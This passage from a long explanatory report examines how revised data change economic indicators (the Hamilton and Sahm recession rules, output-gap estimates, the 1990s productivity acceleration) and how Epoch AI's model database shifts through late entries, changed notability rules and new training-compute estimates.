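Piger began publishing the model's recession probabilities in August 2006. The 2008 recession showed why this caution is useful. The probability for September 2008 was 99.2% when that month's data came in, but the first estimate for October was only 16.1%, because industrial production and income appeared to be growing again. Later data showed that the recession was still under way in October, though someone who looked only at the newest figure might have concluded that it was over.

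The updated probabilities for July, August and September were all above 80%. According to Hamilton, the rule would therefore have signaled on January 1, 2009 that a recession had begun in February 2008. The committee had announced a month earlier that the peak was in December 2007. The rule was faster at the trough. It would have signaled in January 2010 that a recovery had begun in July 2009, while the committee had still not announced the recession's end when Hamilton wrote in July 2010.

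### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a much simpler rule while at the Federal Reserve. According to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*, the original purpose was to trigger stimulus payments to households automatically at the start of a recession. The rule uses only the national unemployment rate. If u(t) is the rate in month t, its three-month average m(t) and the indicator S(t) are

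m(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

S(t) = m(t) − min[m(t−1), ..., m(t−12)]

The rule signals a recession when S(t) reaches 0.50 percentage points, as it did in July 2024. The unemployment rates published for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, which average 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months was 3.60%, so S(t) was 0.53 percentage points.

Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a series on the FRED database, bases each month's value on the unemployment rates available in that month, which form a single column of a revision triangle. Some of those rates may already have been revised. The July 2024 value, for example, used 2023 rates that BLS had revised in January 2024, so DatasetIQ's description of the series as using rates before any revision is not quite right. A revised Sahm series applies the formula to the latest available rates for every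 month, so its past values can change each year.

These changes are usually small, but they can still matter when the indicator is near the threshold. BLS revises the unemployment rate only once a year, when it updates the factors that remove regular seasonal movements. If it lowered one of the three rates behind the July 2024 signal by 0.1 points, the indicator would be exactly 0.50 and the signal would remain. If it lowered two of them by that amount, the indicator would be 0.47 and the signal would disappear from the revised series but remain in the real-time series.

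The indicator soon fell below the threshold again. FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows 0.43 for October 2024 and 0.27 for February 2025. FRED Trends, under the same title, shows 0.10 for July 2025, 81% lower than a year earlier. According to jbmacro's *Are Economic Indicators Broken?*, some economists still expected the NBER to date a recession to 2024. More than two years after the signal, the NBER has not done so, and since 1980 it has announced every peak within about a year, so the signal was almost certainly a false alarm. Convex Trade, a market data site, nevertheless credits the rule with a perfect record since 1970.

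Testing a rule on old vintages might not reveal this kind of weakness. Hamilton gives the example of a leading index developed by the economists Stock and Watson, which failed to predict the 1990 recession. One component, the gap between interest rates on company and government debt, had jumped before earlier recessions but barely moved in 1990. Market interest rates are not revised, so this component would have looked just as good in a real-time test on earlier recessions as in a test on current data.

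### Speed, false alarms and reversals

A rule that announces recessions quickly has to rely on figures that may still change. Suppose the rule signals a recession whenever the first release of quarterly GDP growth is below zero. Assume also that, whatever the first release, revisions follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the standard deviation of 1.56 points from BEA's 2024 study. A first release of −0.9% then has a 28% chance of being revised above zero. With a stricter threshold of −2%, that chance is at most 10%.

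But the stricter threshold would miss more recession quarters. The original study included 45 of them, according to Econbrowser, the website where Hamilton publishes the GDP-based rule's results. GDP grew in 19 of those quarters, so a threshold of zero catches the other 26. Based on the bell curve for recession quarters, a threshold of −2% would catch only about 18. These counts use revised data, so the number of correct alarms at the time could have been higher or lower.

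Waiting for more data also reduces the risk of error. Most of the benefit of Chauvet and Hamilton's extra quarter of waiting probably comes from seeing whether growth stays weak. Waiting only for the third estimate of GDP growth provides little of that benefit, because that estimate is hardly more accurate on average than the advance estimate.

Models can sometimes identify a recession both quickly and correctly. In April 2008, Chauvet used a model closely related to the four-indicator one to announce that a recession had begun in December 2007. The committee reached the same conclusion eight months later. But Hamilton warns that monthly models should be used cautiously as automatic rules, partly because the relationships among their indicators change over time.

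How cautious a rule should be depends on what people do with its signal. A forecaster can change a published recession probability the following month, but a government cannot easily get back stimulus payments it has sent to households after the data are revised. The NBER committee, which dates recessions for the historical record, waits until a turning point is no longer in doubt. Since 1980 it has usually taken 4 to 12 months to announce a peak and 8 to 21 months to announce a trough.

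### Revised data as a record of the past

A revised indicator may still be the better record of what happened. Croushore notes that revisions generally improve data. For example, Croushore considers the US price index for personal consumption expenditures, whose revisions bring in better methods and more current weights, superior to the consumer price index, whose seasonally unadjusted figures BLS does not revise. Heij and colleagues made their forecasts with real-time data but judged them against the newest vintage, which they considered the most reliable account of actual growth. For the same reason, a historian of the 2001 recession should prefer the GDP figures of October 2002 to those of the previous January.

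This argument applies to some changes in the leading index better than to others. Corrected figures for new orders measure new orders more accurately. Replacing one component with another that happened to turn at the right time can make the index match past recessions more closely, but it does not show that the index would have predicted them at the time. McGuckin and Ozyildirim report that the 1996 list of components removed two false signals from the index's history, but anyone who had followed the index before then could already have acted on those signals.

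## The output gap and the 1990s productivity acceleration: trends that looked different later

The output gap is the difference between an economy's actual output and its potential output, the level it can sustain without pushing up inflation. A positive gap suggests an overheating economy, and a negative one suggests idle workers and factories. Nobody observes potential output, so economists estimate it, often by drawing a trend through past output. If q(t) is the logarithm of output and μ(t) is its trend, the gap is

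z(t) = q(t) − μ(t)

and 100·z(t) is roughly the gap in percent. Estimating today's gap requires today's value of the trend, which is the part of a trend that later data change most.

### Eight estimates of the gap

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight methods on US data for 1966 to 1997, using Croushore and Stark's vintages. Three of the methods fit a fixed shape to log output: a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a line with a bend at the end of 1973, when growth slowed. A fourth, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, draws a smooth trend by minimizing

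Σ [q(t) − μ(t)]² + 1600·Σ [μ(t+1) − 2μ(t) + μ(t−1)]².

The first sum penalizes distance from the data and the second penalizes changes in the trend's growth rate.

The other four methods are statistical models in which random shocks move both the trend and the cycle around it. In Watson's model, the trend has a constant average growth rate. The Harvey–Clark model lets that growth rate drift. Kuttner's model adds inflation to Watson's, and the Gerlach–Smets model adds it to Harvey–Clark's. Both use the theory that inflation tends to rise when output is above potential.

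Orphanides and van Norden then calculated the gap for each quarter t in up to four ways.

| Estimate | Data vintage | Parameters fitted to | Observations used for quarter t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Available in quarter t | Data up to t | Up to t |
| Pseudo-real-time | 2000 Q1 | Data up to t | Up to t |
| Full-sample parameters | 2000 Q1 | All data | Up to t |
| Final | 2000 Q1 | All data | All |

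Each row differs from the one above it in one respect, so the differences between successive rows measure the effects of revised data, re-estimated parameters and later observations. The third estimate exists only for the four statistical models, because the Hodrick–Prescott filter has no parameters to estimate and the last two effects cannot be separated for the three fixed shapes.

The next table gives the size of each effect as a root mean square, in percentage points of output. The effects do not add up to the total because they partly offset each other.

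| Method | Total revision | Revised data | Re-estimated parameters | Later observations | Total ÷ standard deviation of final gap | Quarters with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.12 | 1.44 | (in next column) | 4.34 | 1.32 | 49% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.91 | 1.06 | (in next column) | 2.63 | 1.07 | 35% |
| Line with 1973 bend | 1.78 | 1.10 | (in next column) | 1.51 | 0.69 | 22% |
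| Hodrick–Prescott | 1.83 | 0.66 | none | 1.60 | 1.11 | 41% |
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 42% |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 1.14 | 2.82 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 49% |
| Harvey–Clark | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 41% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. With a straight-line trend, the real-time and final estimates had opposite signs in almost half of all quarters. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, so once the real-time estimates were too low, they usually stayed too low for some time. Around business-cycle peaks, the real-time estimates from all eight methods were too low on average, seven of them by more than 1.5 points.

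The line with a bend did best, but an analyst had to know about the bend to use it. Orphanides and van Norden assumed that an analyst would have added the 1973 bend only from 1977, when economists had enough evidence for it, so even the best method used the wrong trend for three years. Adding inflation did not make the estimates more reliable, because the extra parameters added their own errors.

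### Why the end of a series is hard to estimate

In most rows of the table, data revisions account for the smaller part of the total change. The rest would have happened even if the statistics office had published perfect figures the first time.

An invented series shows why. Log output, in percent, is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 6 in five successive years, so it grows 2% a year and then stalls. A straight-line trend fitted to these values reaches 6.8 in the fifth year, which makes that year's gap −0.8%. Two more years of data change this estimate, even though the first five values stay the same. If output returns to its old path, with values of 10 and 12, the new trend value for the fifth year is 7.6 and the gap is −1.6%. If output stays at 6 instead, the trend value is 5.3 and the gap is +0.7%.

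The stall could be a temporary dip or the start of slower trend growth, and only data from later years can show which. A trend estimate in the middle of a series uses data from both sides, but at the end it uses only data up to that point and gives the most weight to the newest observation, which is also the most open to revision. For a straight line fitted to n evenly spaced points, an observation's weight in its own trend value is 1/n in the middle and about 4/n at the end. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter applied to a long quarterly series, the weight is about 0.06 in the middle and 0.20 at the end. Part of any recent slump is therefore included in the trend at first and drops out as more quarters are added.

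In the Watson and Kuttner models, re-estimating the parameters changed the estimates more than adding later observations with the parameters held fixed. Both models assume constant average trend growth, but US growth slowed over the period, so each additional slow year lowered the estimated growth rate and with it the trend at every date. The parameters changed mainly because the sample grew, so this too is an effect of added years. The Gerlach–Smets model is an exception, because data revisions alone changed its estimates by about as much as all sources of revision combined.

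A pseudo-real-time test, which cuts off a current dataset at an earlier date, would have revealed most of these problems. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the correlation with the final gap was 0.49 for the real-time estimates and 0.55 for the pseudo-real-time ones. Old vintages are needed to measure the effect of revised figures, but not to show how unstable a trend is at its end.

### Interest-rate rules

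Errors in the gap matter to central banks because many proposed rules for interest rates depend on it. The best known is the rule that the economist John Taylor published in 1993:

i = 2 + π + 0.5·(π − 2) + 0.5·z

where i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation and z is the output gap, all in percent. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, found that the rule's recommendations based on the data of the day differed considerably from those based on revised data. An earlier version of the paper, Orphanides (1998), reported that they were still changing substantially a year after the quarter in question.

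The straight-line trend gives an extreme example. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the real-time gap was about −10.5%, while Orphanides and van Norden put the final estimate near zero. At the same inflation rate, the real-time gap would have lowered the recommended interest rate by about 5 percentage points, while the final gap would have barely changed it.

The Federal Reserve's own estimates had smaller but still substantial errors. Orphanides and van Norden report that revisions to its staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a root mean square of 2.84 points, larger than the gap's standard deviation of 2.44 points, as estimated at the end of 1994. Under Taylor's rule, a 2.84-point error in the gap changes the recommended interest rate by 1.4 points.

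Revised data can also mislead historians. A researcher who compares past interest rates with today's estimates of the output gap may conclude that officials ignored a slump or a boom that did not appear in the figures available at the time. Orphanides found that descriptions of past Federal Reserve policy based on revised data were misleading.

In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found a similar problem in forecasting. Many final estimates of the gap seemed quite useful for predicting inflation, but real-time estimates from the same methods were much less useful.

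### Attempts to make the gap more reliable

*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates* argues that an inaccurate point estimate can still be informative if it comes with a range that reflects its uncertainty. All four statistical models provide ranges, but for Watson's and Kuttner's models, the actual revisions were much larger than the stated errors implied. For the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models, the revisions were no larger than the stated errors implied, but the 95% ranges included zero in virtually every quarter from 1966 to 1997, so a central bank usually could not use them to tell whether the economy was above or below potential.

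Edge and Rudd reported in 2016 that the Federal Reserve's estimates of the output gap had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that this improvement looks much smaller once the final estimates include the revisions that followed the global financial crisis. The estimates no longer have the downward bias of the 1980s, but revisions are still as large as the gap itself. The result of the reliability test depends on which vintage the researcher treats as final, because estimates of the gap can change a good deal even after many years.

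Newer methods try to avoid the problem at the end of the series. In 2018 Hamilton, whose recession rule appears in the previous section, proposed a filter that uses an equation to predict output from data about two years old and treats the prediction error as the cycle. Later observations can change the estimate only by changing the equation's coefficients. In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues combine many economic series in a model that allows long-run growth and volatility to change. They report that the model detects shifts in growth promptly and reliably in real-time data.

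Small revisions do not prove that a method is accurate. If a method always put the output gap at zero, its estimates would never be revised. Orphanides and van Norden therefore treat the size of revisions as only a lower bound on the total error.

### What analysts saw in the 1990s

US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew slowly from about 1973 to 1995 and faster afterwards. The change began as the internet spread and companies invested heavily in computers, but the official figures did not show it at first.

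In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected the annual figures available to economists each January. The table shows percentage growth in output per hour outside farming.

| Reference year | January 1996 vintage | January 1997 | January 1998 | January 1999 | January 2000 | January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
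| 1995 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | – | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1997 | – | – | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1998 | – | – | – | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

(The first release for each year is partly an estimate, because the fourth quarter's figure had not yet come out.)

Data available in January 1997 showed average productivity growth of about 0.5% for 1995 and 1996, which looked like a slowdown. The January 2004 vintage puts the average for the same two years at about 1.6%. Most of the difference comes from 1996, whose growth rate was revised from 0.7% to 2.5% over two years.

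An analyst two years earlier would have made the opposite mistake. In the January 1995 vintage, productivity grew by 1.5% in 1993 and 2.2% in 1994, but a year later both figures had been revised down to 0.5% or less. The US statistics office switched to a new method of weighting prices in 1996, which may explain part of the revision.

Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, followed the figures month by month. Data published during most of 1995 suggested that productivity growth was picking up, but by mid-1996 revisions had removed the increase. In the third quarter of 1997, the published data began to suggest that productivity had accelerated in 1995 and 1996, but they did not clearly support this until mid-1998. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had already argued that productivity was accelerating, based on company reports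 and data for individual industries.

A large revision followed in late 1999, when BEA began to count software purchases as investment. Until then it had treated software as an input that companies used up in making other products, which left it out of GDP. Together with other changes, this raised measured growth over a long period. In Edge and colleagues' figures, average productivity growth for 1995–1998 rose from 1.7% in the January 1999 vintage to 2.1% in the vintage a year later. But the average for 1990–1994 rose even more, from 1.0% to 1.7%, so the measured acceleration between the two periods shrank from 0.7 to 0.4 percentage points.

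First releases were generally a poor guide to later figures. Anderson and Kliesen compared the first figure for growth over four quarters with the latest available one, for 1985 to 2005. The average revision was close to zero, but the average absolute revision was 1.0 percentage point. A regression of the later figure on the first had a slope of 0.56, so the early figures contained noise as well as news. The regression implied a later figure of 1.7% for a first release of 1%, and 2.9% for a first release of 3%.

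Revisions can continue for decades. The earlier productivity slowdown is usually dated to 1973, and the first estimate of productivity growth for that year was about 3%. Statisticians later cut the estimate sharply, then raised it again from the late 1980s. By 2004, it was higher than the original and no longer showed a slowdown in 1973.

### How forecasters learned of the change

Edge and colleagues also compared published forecasts of long-run productivity growth with a simple formula. Each year, the formula moves the old estimate of trend growth, ĝ(t−1), part of the way towards the latest annual growth rate, Δp(t):

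ĝ(t) = ĝ(t−1) + 0.115·[Δp(t) − ĝ(t−1)].

The number 0.115, called the gain, reflects how much the trend varies compared with the temporary ups and downs around it. A low gain keeps one unusual year from changing the estimate much, but it also makes the estimate slow to adjust when the trend changes. If trend growth rises permanently by one point and there is no noise, the estimate takes six years to reflect half of the increase.

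The table shows estimates of long-run growth, in percent, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The last two rows show the formula's estimates in a real-time test and in a pseudo-real-time test on the 2004 vintage.

| Estimate | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
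| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| CEA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Formula, real-time data | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Formula, 2004 data | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The forecasters lowered their estimates slightly just as the acceleration was beginning, then raised them sharply in early 2000, after the data revision of late 1999. The formula's estimates follow a similar dip and rise when calculated from real-time data. The dip disappears when they are calculated from revised data, which makes the forecasters' delay look less reasonable than it was.

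Between 1997 and 2000, the formula's real-time estimate rose by 0.9 points. On the 2004 data it rose by only 0.2 points, so most of the real-time rise came from revisions to earlier years' data. Over the longer period from 1997 to 2004, revisions and added years contributed about equally. The estimate was 1.0% on the data available in January 1997. Using the 2004 data for the same years raises it by 0.7 points to 1.7%, and including the later years raises it by another 0.8 points to 2.5%.

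The forecasters themselves attributed a smaller effect to the revision. When asked in the fall of 1999 how the new accounts had changed their estimates of long-run growth, they reported an average increase of about 0.2 points. Between February 1999 and February 2000, their average estimate for productivity growth rose by 0.7 points. Strong growth in 1999 presumably also led them to raise their estimates. The formula is also less certain than its close fit suggests, since the ranges for some estimates of the gain include zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never changes.

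Economists had been similarly slow to recognize the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run productivity growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It lowered the estimate to 1.5% only in 1979, about six years after the slowdown began.

### Dating the productivity break

Economists could also use a statistical procedure to find the date. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviewed methods for detecting and dating breaks and applied them to productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing. *US Labor Productivity*, part of the documentation for the software package strucchange, reanalyzes Hansen's monthly series, which runs from March 1947 to April 2001. Its model predicts each month's growth from the previous month's, using an equation that can change at each break.

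The best date for a single break is December 1981, but the best dates for two breaks are July 1965 and April 1991. The Bayesian information criterion favors no break (−4,221), by a very small margin over one break (−4,220) and a larger one over two (−4,213). Anyone looking for the 1990s acceleration could cite the 1991 date, but it depends on allowing two breaks, which the data hardly support.

The same page also runs a monitoring test, which checks whether new data still fit an old relationship. *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) developed such tests. This one takes 1964–1979 as its stable period, adds up the later prediction errors and signals a change when the sum crosses a boundary. It signals a change in August 1998 with one boundary and in May 2000 with another. The test is pseudo-real-time, meaning that it runs on later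 figures, so the signal could have come earlier or later with the figures available at the time.

Standard tests are weakest for recent breaks. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the sample as candidate dates, because estimates from only a few observations at either end are misleading. With annual productivity data starting in 1948, a test following this rule could not consider 1995 as the start of a new growth rate until the 2003 figure was available.

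Break dates in the middle of a sample can be uncertain too. In Hansen's example, which uses an equation for forecasting US GDP from 1960 to 2011, the best estimate of the break date is the last quarter of 1980. One method gives a 90% range from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for smaller breaks, gives a range from 1981 to 2011, which excludes that estimate.

### How far the break moved

Edge and colleagues' data vintages let us follow one break through successive revisions. The calculation below uses annual growth rates starting in 1990, the first year in their table. It fits one change in average growth, which is equivalent to a change in the slope of log productivity, with at least three years on each side. The last column gives the results under the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria.

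| Vintage | Last year of data | New growth rate begins | Growth before | Growth after | Do both criteria favor a break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 1997 | 1993 | 1.5% | 0.8% | No |
| January 1999 | 1998 | 1996 | 0.9% | 2.0% | No |
| January 2001 | 2000 | 1998 | 1.7% | 3.3% | Yes |
| January 2002 | 2001 | 1996 | 1.5% | 2.4% | No |
| January 2004 | 2003 | 1998 | 1.6% | 3.2% | Yes |

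The best-fitting break was a slowdown in the January 1998 data and an acceleration in the January 1999 data. The extra year of data was only part of the reason. Revisions had also almost doubled the figure for 1996, so the January 1999 data show growth rising in 1995 even when limited to 1990–1997.

Between the January 1999 and January 2004 vintages, the estimated break moved from 1996 to 1998. Applying the same method to the 2004 vintage cut off after 1998 separates the effect of revision from that of the five added years. The break then stays at 1996, so the added years account for the whole shift. Revision reduced the estimated increase in growth from 1.1 to 0.8 points, and the added years then raised it to 1.6.

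Revision mattered more for an analyst in January 2001. The first release for 2000 showed growth of 4.4%, and both criteria favored a break in 1998. By 2004, revisions had cut the figure to 2.8%. If the 2004 vintage is cut off after 2000, neither criterion favors a break, and a break in 1996 fits about as well as one in 1998. Strong growth in 2002 and 2003 restored the evidence for a break in 1998. An analyst who compared only the 2001 and 2004 results would conclude that nothing had changed, although revisions had removed the original evidence for the break and newer data had supplied new evidence.

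These dates are estimated from 8 to 14 annual figures and depend on the method's settings. If the method required only two years on each side of a break, the best date in the 2004 vintage would be 2002. Edge and colleagues tested a much longer series, from 1948 to 2003, for a single break at any date. The p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if no break had occurred, was about 10% for the nonfarm sector and about 1% for the whole business sector, which includes farms.

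## Epoch AI's model database: late entries, changed rules and new estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, keeps a public database of AI models. Its staff record facts such as each model's developer, release date and training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many published AI trends are based on this database, and its figures for past years keep changing, much as GDP figures do.

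Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes near-daily additions of new releases and older models that staff have newly identified as notable. Staff usually start with the facts that are easy to find, so a compute estimate may follow much later. Citation counts for papers listed in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, update automatically at the start of each month. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent models can take months.

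More than a third of the database's net growth between two snapshots came from late entries, models that were already out when Epoch AI took the first snapshot. That snapshot, which Epoch used for an analysis of Chinese models, contained 2,361 models on January 7, 2025. Malik (2026), in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a student report from the University of Calgary, profiled a later file with 3,237. Malik counted 538 models from 2025 and none from 2026, so about 2,700 were from earlier years, over 300 more than the whole database held in January 2025.

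Staff can also redate or hide entries. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, tells them to date a model to July 1 if they know only its year, so learning the exact date can shift the entry by up to six months. They can label an entry "Wrong" or mark it for exclusion, which hides it from the list of notable models without deleting it.

### Changing rules for notable and frontier models

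Many studies of AI trends use only the models that Epoch marks as notable. A model must meet only one of several criteria, such as a state-of-the-art result, many citations, historical significance or more than a million monthly users. Epoch also marks models as frontier if they ranked near the top by training compute when they came out. Dated copies of its pages show four changes to these rules.

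| Rule | Before | After | Changed between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable by training cost | No such criterion | Over $1 million | February 2024 and April 2025 |
| Notable by training cost | Over $1 million | Over $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater | April 2025 and June 2026 |
| Notable by citations | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 | May 2025 and June 2026 |
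| Frontier by training compute | Top 10 at release | Top 5 at release | July and October 2026 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) quotes the flat $1 million rule, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) still refers to 1,000 citations. *Inclusion* gives the newer versions of both rules. Epoch AI's data page used the top 10 for frontier models in July 2026 and the top 5 in October.

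The dates are imprecise because Epoch AI's *Changelog* has few details. As of May 2026, it had three entries, none of which mentioned the citation or cost thresholds. In an entry dated May 2, 2025, staff wrote that they had clarified the frontier criterion, but not how. In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave the threshold as 1,000 citations on its data page, although its documentation had listed 5,000 since June at the latest.

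A higher citation threshold mainly affects academic models that used little compute, since expensive commercial models can qualify by cost. Recent papers have had little time to reach even 1,000 citations, so most of the models that lose their notable status will be older. Removing small models from early years raises the start of a trend line fitted to all notable models, which makes the line flatter.

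The cost threshold now rises with the cost of the most expensive model. In Malik's file that model cost about $388 million, which puts the threshold at about $3.9 million. It is unclear from the rule whether staff compare an old model with the most expensive model of its own time or of today. If they use today's, every training run that sets a cost record could remove older models from the notable group.

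The stricter rules may already be keeping models out of the notable file. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and 156 of them were notable. By March 2026, the file of such models had 491 rows, but Malik could match only 157 of them by name to the notable file. Mismatched names could explain part of the low count, and many of the added models might have failed the old criteria too.

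A model's status can change even under fixed rules. If a 2021 paper passes 5,000 citations in 2026, its model becomes notable and enters the series with a 2021 date.

### One late entry and the frontier

Because frontier status depends on rank, adding one model can change the status of others. Suppose a database counts a model as frontier if it was in the top 2 by compute at release. Model L came out in February, but the curators don't add it until the next year.

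| Model | Released | Compute | Rank at release, without L | Rank at release, with L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| L | February | 20 | – | 1 |
| B | March | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | June | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| D | September | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| E | December | 30 | 1 | 1 |

Without L, all five models are on the frontier. With L, models B, C and D drop off it, though their figures have not changed. A line fitted to the logarithm of frontier compute gives growth of 3.3 times a year in the first vintage and 2.5 times in the second. Under a top-3 rule, no model would drop off the frontier, but estimated growth would fall further, to 2.0 times a year, because L would raise the early part of the line while B, C and D remained in the fit.

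Epoch AI's analyses have also defined the frontier in different ways. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses the top 5 language models at release. In its analysis of Chinese models, Epoch took the top 10 of all models in each group of countries and then selected the language models from those. This order leaves out language models from before 2020 that were still far from the overall frontier.

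### How Epoch estimates training compute

Developers often do not publish a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate it. Staff prefer to count the operations when they know enough about the model. For a typical language model, the formula is

C ≈ 6·N·D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1-405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, thus comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

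The second method estimates compute from the hardware and training time. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days of computing on a single V100 chip. Epoch multiplied this by the chip's top speed of 125 trillion operations a second and assumed that training used 30% of that speed, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, and assuming 50% would have given 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

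If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Staff use models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating score to compute. They then find the compute at which each curve reaches the new model's score and take the median across benchmarks.

A simple version of the curve shows why the result can be sensitive. Let s be the score as a fraction of the maximum, m the midpoint of the curve and k its steepness. Then

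s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(log₁₀C − m)))

log₁₀C = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k.

With m = 25 and k = 2, raising a score from 80% to 85% increases the compute estimate by about half, while raising it from 90% to 95% multiplies the estimate by 2.4. A small correction to a benchmark score can therefore change the estimate a lot when the score is close to the maximum.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. At the growth rate of 4.4 times a year given in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), an error of 2.2 times equals about half a year of growth.

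Two of the seven estimates in Epoch's test table would have wrongly put a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵. A Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10²⁴ but was estimated at 2.0 × 10²⁵. Five of the seven estimates were too high, although seven cases are too few to establish a bias.

Estimates for new models can also be too high because developers learn to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates a newer model's compute. Epoch therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models with imputed figures, or for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation when they answer.

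Imputed estimates also depend on each other. Adding a reference model to the fit can move a curve and change the estimate for every model imputed from that benchmark. Other estimates are calculated directly from another model's estimate. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴, but Epoch staff raised the estimate to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.

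Some of the largest revisions have filled in blanks, as these four models show.

| Model | Earlier entry | Later entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Unknown, 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵, mid-2025 |
| Sora | Unknown, 2024 | Over 10²⁵ but no figure, mid-2025 |
| GPT-4o | Missing, January 7, 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵, April 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Missing, January 7, 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁵, mid-2025 |

The blanks for Claude 3 and Sora come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. For the January 2025 analysis, staff imputed 11 missing figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but kept them out of the main dataset because they were too speculative. By April, the database listed GPT-4o as the largest model of 2024, and Kumar and Manning used its figure for GPT-4o in their forecast. Llama 3.1-405B has the same figure after rounding, so a small revision to GPT-4o's figure could change which model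 was the largest.

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also uncertain. The recorded 3.6 × 10²⁵ is near the top of the 1–4 × 10²⁵ range that Epoch AI gives for the model when explaining its estimate for a later one.

Epoch labels its estimates by confidence. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within 10 and a "Speculative" one within about 31, each with 90% probability. Before June 2024, the labels described how many assumptions an estimate needed, so the same label means something different in an older vintage.

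### Counting models above 10²⁵ FLOP

The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above that threshold. To find them, Epoch AI searched the recent releases of leading developers, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It identified 33, not counting fine-tuned variants separately. It also found 22 that were probably below the threshold but could not be confidently ruled out. The newest models on the list came out in May 2025, so these are mid-2025 counts.

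Kumar and Manning report two earlier counts, 24 models at the end of 2024 and 30 in mid-April 2025. Sorting the 33 models on the later list by public release date shows how much of the increase came from new models.

| Reference date | Count published earlier | Models on the mid-2025 list released by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 24 | 21 |
| Mid-April 2025 | 30 | 29 |
| Mid-2025 | – | 33 |

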